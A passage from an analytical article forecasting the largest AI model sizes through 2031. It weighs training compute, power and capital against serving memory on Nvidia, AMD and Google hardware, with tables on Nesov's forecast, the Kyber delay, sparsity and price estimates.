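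|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 690,000 | 4.4 × 10²⁷ |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | 7 × 10²⁷ |
| October 2027, planned | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| January 2028, planned | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |

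A single site has therefore been large enough for Nesov's 2026 run since early 2025. But developers rarely give a whole site to one run, because they also need chips for serving, reinforcement learning and experiments. It is hard to tell from outside how much compute goes into the final training run. Epoch AI could estimate the share for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, because their stock market filings give their spending on research compute. In theory, companies that are catching up can learn from the leaders, so they should need fewer experiments and put more of their research compute into the final training run. MiniMax's share fits this idea but Z.ai's does not. Epoch AI has only three data points and calls the evidence inconclusive.

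### Power and money

The New Carlisle site draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled and hardware costs rose 1.9-fold each year.

At those rates, it takes about a year and a half for compute to grow enough for a model with twice as many active parameters. By then the largest cluster needs almost three times the power and costs 2.6 times as much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power draw of AI computing worldwide at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. In June 2026, Epoch AI also projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. After that,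 they would have to pay for further growth by borrowing, selling shares or spending their savings.

If a shortage of power or money stopped companies from building clusters with more chips, faster chips would still raise training compute by about 1.6-fold a year. The compute-optimal number of active parameters would grow by only about 26% a year, as long as there was enough training text.

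## Forecasts of which limit binds in each year

Vladimir Nesov forecasts that training compute will be the main limit on model size from 2028. He assumes that Nvidia's 144-package Kyber racks will be common by then, but SemiAnalysis reports that Kyber has been delayed to 2028. Without those racks, memory would keep limiting the sparsest models until about 2030. Models with a sparsity ratio of 8x would still barely fit on the racks available in 2028.

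### Nesov's forecast

For each year, Nesov compares a serving ceiling with a compute-side size. The serving ceiling is the model size his read-time bound allows for FP4 weights at 80 tokens per second. The compute-side size is the total parameter count of the compute-optimal model for that year's largest training run. If the compute-side size exceeds the ceiling, memory is the binding limit, because the developer could train a model too big to serve at that speed.

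| Year | Serving hardware | Serving ceiling | Training compute | Sparsity ratio | Compute-side size | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 H100 servers | 1.3 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 8x | 1.4 trillion | About equal |
| 2024 | 1 H200 server | 1.1 trillion | 2 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 4.2 trillion | Memory |
| 2025 | 2 GB200 racks | 27 trillion | 6 × 10²⁶ | 8x | 7.2 trillion | Compute |
| 2026 | 1 GB300 rack or 2 GB200 racks | 20 or 27 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 10 trillion | Compute at 8x, memory at 30x |
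| 2027 | 4 Rubin racks | 83 trillion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8x | 30 trillion | Compute at 8x, memory at 30x |
| 2028 | 4 Kyber racks | 442 trillion | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 240 trillion | Compute |
| 2029 | 3 eight-rack Feynman systems | 1,700 trillion | 8 × 10²⁸ | 30x | 650 trillion | Compute |
| 2030 | 4 eight-rack Feynman systems | 2,900 trillion | 1 × 10²⁹ | 30x | 790 trillion | Compute |
| 2031 | Systems from 2030 | At least 2,900 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30x | 1,400 trillion | Compute |

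Memory limited model size most in 2024, when the available compute supported a model almost four times as large as memory allowed. In 2026 and 2027, models with 8x sparsity fit comfortably, but the best models with 30x sparsity would have about 28 trillion and 96 trillion parameters respectively, slightly more than the hardware can serve. Nesov expects this obstacle to disappear in 2028.

The ceilings assume that operators have installed enough of a new system about a year after its release. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 early in 2025, before GB200 racks were common. Nesov guesses that the model was about as large as his compute-side size for that year. Such a model would need a pipeline of five B200 servers and could reach at most 44 tokens per second, so memory was still a limit for a developer releasing it then. The same could happen in 2027 if Rubin racks spread slowly. Operators would then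 have to serve that year's models on Blackwell racks, whose ceiling of 20 to 27 trillion is just below the compute-side size of 30 trillion.

Nesov derives training compute from electrical power. He estimates that the chips used for the largest training run drew about 0.3 gigawatts in 2026, and he expects 1 gigawatt in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 11 in 2031. The later figures depend on guesses about hardware that doesn't exist yet. For example, he assumes that Feynman will draw 30% more power per compute die than Rubin and have 60% more FP8 speed.

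A commenter questioned the forecast's estimate that a leading developer will have 3 to 4 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, had said that Anthropic would reach 5 or 6 gigawatts. Nesov replied that Patel's figure includes chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models to their own customers, which Anthropic can't use for training. If the higher figure were correct and developers used the same share of it for pretraining, the model for 2027 would be about 40% larger, at 43 trillion parameters, and would still fit on four Rubin racks.

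### The jump to 240 trillion parameters

The forecast model size for 2028 is about 24 times that for 2026, which surprised some commenters. If active parameters grow with the square root of compute, a model 24 times larger would normally need 576 times the compute, but Nesov expects compute to grow only 15-fold.

The rest comes from two of Nesov's assumptions. Compute alone would raise the number of active parameters 3.9-fold, but the higher ratio of tokens to parameters at 30x sparsity lowers this to 2.8-fold. The shortage of text then raises it to about sixfold, because he uses part of the leftover compute for extra parameters. Moving from 8x to 30x sparsity multiplies the total number of parameters by a further 3.75.

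The 2028 model would therefore improve on the 2026 model by much less than its size suggests. Nesov estimates that it will have 20 to 30 times the effective training compute, and he expects the improvement to be about as large as the gap between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. A developer who stayed at 8x sparsity and found repeated text as good as new text could use the same compute to train a model with only 42 trillion parameters.

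The forecast's starting point is also uncertain. Nesov thinks the 2026 run probably produced Claude Mythos 5, which would put that model near 10 trillion parameters. Quilici and colleagues place Mythos in the same size range as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. Neither estimate has much evidence behind it, and Anthropic hasn't published the size. If the lower estimate is right, the forecast overstates the largest model of 2026 almost fourfold, which would fit with developers' habit of building models smaller than the compute-optimal size and training them for longer. If the 2028 forecast is too high by the same factor, the largest model that year would have about 65 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion.

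### The 2028 ceiling without Kyber

The Kyber delay affects serving much more than training. Nesov assumes that developers can train the 2028 model on Blackwell chips, so the delay does not change the model size that training compute allows. It does change the serving ceiling, because a model with 442 trillion parameters requires four Kyber racks with 110 TB of HBM each.

The recalculated figures from here on use Nesov's method but are not part of his forecast. They assume that operators in 2028 have only 72-package racks. A Rubin rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, so four of them could serve 83 trillion FP4 parameters, the same as in 2027. The 30x-sparse model, with 240 trillion parameters, would no longer fit. A model with 8x sparsity would fit, with about 9.4 trillion active and 75 trillion total parameters.

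The margin for that second model is very thin. Nvidia has lowered Rubin's rated memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB per second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). With capacity still at 288 GB, the read time rises from 13 to 15 ms, the figure Reiner Pope used in April after rounding the bandwidth to 20 TB per second. Four racks then need 37.5 ms for a pass, which is all the time available at 80 tokens per second. If each hand-over between racks took 2 ms, only three racks would fit, and the ceiling would fall to 62 trillion parameters. Nvidia also cut the speed of the links inside the rack by 17%, so exchanges between experts would take more of the time.

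### The revised Rubin Ultra

Some operators should have Rubin Ultra by 2028, but probably with less memory than Nvidia first planned. The table applies the read-time bound to the four memory options and the pin speeds that TrendForce gave, again for 72-package racks with eight memory stacks per package. The last column gives the highest sparsity ratio at which the compute-side model for 2028 would still fit, assuming that the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises smoothly between 8x and 30x sparsity.

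| Rack | Read time | Racks at 80 tokens/s | FP4 ceiling | Highest sparsity that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 15 ms | 4 | 83 trillion | 9x |
| Rubin Ultra, 8-high HBM4 | 7.8–8.5 ms | 7–8 | 97–111 trillion | 11–13x |
| Rubin Ultra, 12-high HBM4 | 11.7–12.8 ms | 4–5 | 83–104 trillion | 9–12x |
| Rubin Ultra, 8-high HBM4E | 7.8–8.9 ms | 7–8 | 129–147 trillion | 15–17x |
| Rubin Ultra, 12-high HBM4E | 11.7–13.4 ms | 4–5 | 111–138 trillion | 13–16x |

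Every version can serve the 75-trillion-parameter model at 80 tokens per second, but none can serve the 240-trillion-parameter one at that speed. The 8-high stacks do not lower the maximum model size, because the pipeline can include more racks.

This agrees with SemiAnalysis's explanation for the switch to shorter stacks. Wallstreetcn's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水，SemiAnalysis：瓶颈在于每单位带宽成本，而非每单位容量成本* reports SemiAnalysis's view that the cost of bandwidth limits inference more than the cost of capacity.

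If each hand-over between racks took 2 ms, 8-high HBM4E would allow a pipeline of five or six racks instead of seven or eight. Its ceiling would fall to between 92 and 111 trillion parameters, about the same as for the 12-high version. A pipeline of eight racks also takes 4.5 times as much rack time per token as a model that fits in one rack, if the groups of users are equally large.

### When compute takes over again

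If Kyber ships in 2028 with the two-die version of Rubin Ultra, and operators need a year to install it, 2029 models could use racks with 28 to 55 TB of HBM. The ceiling would be 166 to 295 trillion parameters, depending on the memory. The table also assumes that Feynman's eight-rack systems, which build on Kyber, ship a year late, though Nvidia has not announced a delay.

| Year | Ceiling in Nesov's forecast | Ceiling after the delay | Best model at 8x | Best model at 30x | Binding limit after the delay |
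|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 83 trillion | 83 trillion | 30 trillion | 96 trillion | Compute at 8x, memory at 30x |
| 2028 | 442 trillion | 83–147 trillion | 75 trillion | 240 trillion | Compute at 8x, memory at 30x |
| 2029 | 1,700 trillion | 166–295 trillion | 210 trillion | 650 trillion | Either at 8x, memory at 30x |
| 2030 | 2,900 trillion | 1,700 trillion | 250 trillion | 790 trillion | Compute |

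The delay means a 30x-sparse model first fits in 2030 instead of 2028. If Feynman arrives on time, the ceiling for 2029 returns to Nesov's 1,700 trillion and the model fits only one year late. That depends on optical links between racks. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's switches with co-packaged optics to be ready only in the Feynman generation, so there would be little time to correct problems.

### Changing one serving assumption at a time

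The next table starts from four Rubin racks in 2028 and changes one assumption in each row. The two models are the best for that year's compute at 8x sparsity (75 trillion parameters) and at 30x sparsity (240 trillion).

| Change | FP4-equivalent ceiling | 8x model fits? | 30x model fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 trillion | Yes | No |
| 160 tokens per second | 21 trillion | No | No |
| 40 tokens per second | 187 trillion | Yes | No |
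| 20 tokens per second | 394 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Two tokens per pass instead of three | 41 trillion | No | No |
| Chips reach 75% of rated bandwidth | 41 trillion | No | No |
| FP8 weights | 41 trillion | No | No |
| Five bits per parameter on average | 66 trillion | No | No |
| About three bits per parameter | 106 trillion | Yes | No |
| Weights fill 25% of HBM | 73 trillion | Just too large | No |
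| Weights fill 75% of HBM | 93 trillion | Yes | No |
| AMD Helios racks | 62 trillion | No | No |
| One Google TPU 8i pod | 332 trillion | Yes | Yes |

The required speed has the largest effect. At 20 tokens per second, 19 Rubin racks in a pipeline could serve the 240-trillion-parameter model without Kyber. A developer could therefore build that model in 2028 and offer it for work that doesn't need fast responses, although its reinforcement learning would be slow.

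Precision matters mainly for the smaller model. At about five bits per parameter, the average in Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter model, a 75-trillion-parameter model would be slightly too large for four Rubin racks. Even at NVFP4's 4.5 bits, the 75-trillion-parameter model would leave no margin.

The share of HBM that holds weights matters little here. In 37.5 ms, a rack can read 52 TB, or two and a half times its memory capacity. A pipeline that spent all of that time reading weights could read at most 104 trillion FP4 parameters, however the operator divided the memory. Compressed caches therefore raise the Rubin ceiling by at most a quarter.

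### Google's pods

Google's chips are the only ones in the table that can serve the 30x-sparse model at full speed. A TPU 8i pod can read all of its HBM in about 33 ms, and the 240-trillion-parameter model would occupy about 830 of its 1,152 packages. On an older Ironwood pod, it would need about 1,250 packages, a seventh of the pod.

*SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, by 龙, reports SemiAnalysis's view that the gap in Nvidia's plans gives Google's TPU 8i and AMD's next generation a chance to overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size. A commenter on Nesov's forecast concluded that OpenAI and other companies that depend on Nvidia would fall behind Anthropic and Google in model size until Nvidia releases Feynman, because those two can use Google's chips.

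That conclusion assumes a model can use most of a pod as one domain, which is uncertain because Google's chips are less closely connected than those in an Nvidia rack. Memory per chip may also shrink, since TrendForce reports that some cloud providers are considering less HBM for the next generation of their own chips (Wallstreetcn, *机构：英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置，或将不限于12Hi HBM4E*).

Google's recent history is a partial test of whether memory was the tightest limit in 2024, because Google had large domains years before Nvidia did. If memory was the tightest limit, Google should have been able to serve models several times larger than its competitors could, but it has not published the model sizes needed to check this. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel suggested that Google's larger domains explain why Gemini had seemed ahead in pretraining. Pope, who used to work at Google, said that larger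 domains were a huge advance but that he could not tell how much of Gemini's success came from higher sparsity and how much from model design or training data.

### Changing the compute-side assumptions

Assumptions about training affect the size of the model that developers would want to serve in 2028.

| Change | Best model at 8x | Best model at 30x |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 trillion | 240 trillion |
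| Twice as many tokens per parameter | 63 trillion | 200 trillion |
| Four times as many tokens per parameter | 53 trillion | 170 trillion |
| Repeated text is as good as new | 42 trillion | 112 trillion |
| Training compute grows 2.5-fold a year from 2026 | 38 trillion | 120 trillion |
| Training compute grows 5-fold a year from 2026 | 108 trillion | 340 trillion |

Nesov's forecast implies that compute grows about 3.9-fold a year between 2026 and 2028, a rate between Epoch AI's estimates for chip sales and for frontier training runs. If training runs continued to grow 5-fold a year, even the 8x-sparse model would be too large for four Rubin racks and would fit only on some versions of Rubin Ultra. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales have since 2024, the 30x-sparse model would fit on racks with HBM4E, or come close.

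How much models gain from repeated text matters about as much. Nesov's rule splits the shortage of text between extra passes and extra parameters, which roughly doubles the size of the 30x-sparse model. If developers could train on the same text four or five times without harm, that model would have 112 trillion parameters and would fit on racks with 8-high HBM4E.

The ratio of tokens to parameters matters less than the dispute about it suggests. A commenter urged Nesov to use the Farseer scaling law, in which the best ratio rises with compute. Nesov replied that Farseer extrapolates from experiments with at most 3 × 10²¹ operations. He prefers to assume that measured ratios stay roughly constant. His ratio of 240 at 30x sparsity is already 12 times the usual 20 from the Chinchilla paper.

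The commenter then checked how well the Chinchilla formula fits Farseer's own training runs. The formula explains over 99% of the variation, but its errors follow a pattern that would arise by chance about twice in a billion cases. This is a good reason to doubt the formula at much larger scale, though the commenter was not sure that Farseer's more complicated formula is correct either.

Even so, a ratio four times higher would shrink the 2028 model by only about 30%. A higher ratio requires more text than the developer has, so some of the compute goes into more parameters instead. The 30x-sparse model would still exceed every ceiling without Kyber.

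### Rival expectations

Few other people attach sizes and dates to their expectations. Most name the limit that they consider most important and leave the years open.

| Source | Expected limit | Sizes or dates |
|---|---|---|
| Nesov | Training compute from 2028 | 10 trillion in 2026, 30 trillion in 2027, 240 trillion in 2028 |
| Pope | Domain size for total parameters, compute cost for active ones | None |
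| Dwarkesh Patel | Memory per domain, until racks became available | About 5 trillion on Blackwell racks |
| Ma and Patterson | Memory and interconnect, for serving | None |
| Epoch AI | The cost of serving users | Model sizes can stay flat while training compute grows |

A commenter on Nesov's forecast also repeated a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters. That would match Nesov's figure for 2026, but OpenAI hasn't published the model's size.

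### Why memory could stay the tighter limit

Pope and Nesov differ mostly about sparsity, although their positions sound opposite. A developer with spare memory can always add experts. In Pope's roofline analysis, this is "a pure win" for serving, because larger batches spread out the time spent reading the extra weights, and operators can keep adding experts until they run out of users. Taken literally, this means that developers will always fill the available memory, so in every year compute would limit active parameters and memory would limit total parameters.

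Nesov's estimates only go up to 30x sparsity. With the Kyber racks he originally assumed, a developer who went to about 60x could have reached the ceiling of 442 trillion parameters. His conclusion that compute is the binding limit from 2028 therefore depends on the assumption that adding experts beyond 30x isn't worthwhile.

*Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, an older study that Pope discussed in the lecture, found that a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters matched a dense model with 1.3 billion, so using 64 experts was equivalent to having about 3.5 times as many active parameters. Newer designs do better, but going from 8x to 30x sparsity still only doubles the effective compute, and in 2028 it would make the model about three times larger.

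Nesov adds that sparser models need more text for each active parameter, so the gain shrinks when text is scarce. One commenter had defended higher sparsity, partly because the large Chinese open models use it. Nesov replied that the developers of those models have too little compute to train denser models of the same size. The commenter then became more open to lower sparsity for the very largest models, but noted that nobody outside the companies knows how much text they have. Video, audio and code from users could make the supply much larger than 200 trillion tokens.

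Very sparse models also need many simultaneous users. By Pope's rule, a model with 30x sparsity needs batches of about 9,000 users. A pipeline of four racks has four batches in progress, so it needs about 36,000 users at once. A popular service can supply that many, but a smaller company would leave much of the hardware idle, so memory would limit it at a lower sparsity.

In their paper on inference hardware, Ma and Patterson also consider memory and interconnect more serious problems than arithmetic. Their argument is about the cost and speed of serving a model, not how large a model a developer can build. It is compatible with Nesov's forecast because a model can fit in memory while its chips still spend most of their time waiting for data.

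### Why price could stop growth before either limit

Developers may also choose models smaller than both limits allow, as they did after ChatGPT's release, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*. Until early 2023, developers tried to reach a given quality with as little training compute as possible, which, under scaling laws, meant enlarging the model as compute grew. Then far more people used the models than the companies had expected, and developers moved towards smaller models trained on more text to reduce serving costs. For example, Meta used much more compute to train Llama 3 70B than Llama 2 70B, although the two are the same size.

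This is a rival explanation for 2024, the year Nesov thinks memory was the tightest limit. Both accounts predict models smaller than the compute-optimal size, so model sizes alone can't distinguish them. Pope also thinks reinforcement learning may have strengthened the incentive. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests that models may now be trained 100-fold beyond the Chinchilla optimum because developers have to generate so much text during training. If the ratio of tokens to parameters were 100 times higher, a model trained with the same compute would have a tenth of the active parameters.

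Nesov estimated the price of his 2028 model from that of Claude Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens and which he assumed has 1.3 trillion active parameters. The 2028 model has 7.9 trillion, about six times as many. A Rubin die does FP4 arithmetic 3.5 times as fast as a GB200 die, but its data-centre time costs about 1.9 times as much, so a dollar buys 1.8 times as many operations. The 2028 model would therefore cost 3.3 times as much to run, which gives a price of $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens.

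Those prices include a gross margin that Nesov puts above 70%, so a developer could lower them considerably, but they are still high enough to matter. GPT-4.5 cost $150 per million output tokens before OpenAI withdrew it from the API. The Kyber delay worsens the estimate, because Nesov assumed that the chips in a Kyber rack would cost about as much to run as those in an ordinary one. On 72-package racks, a model of this size would need a much longer pipeline and would run too slowly for many uses.

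Whether price will hold sizes down again depends partly on the supply of training text. In 2023 and 2024, developers could use additional compute to improve a small model by training it on more data. By 2028, this will be harder. Nesov considers four or five passes over the text plausible. Five passes over 200 trillion tokens would use up a budget of 2 × 10²⁸ operations only if the model had at least 3.3 trillion active parameters, or about 27 trillion in total at 8x sparsity. A developer who wanted a cheaper model would have to put less compute into pretraining and use the rest for reinforcement learning, experiments or serving.
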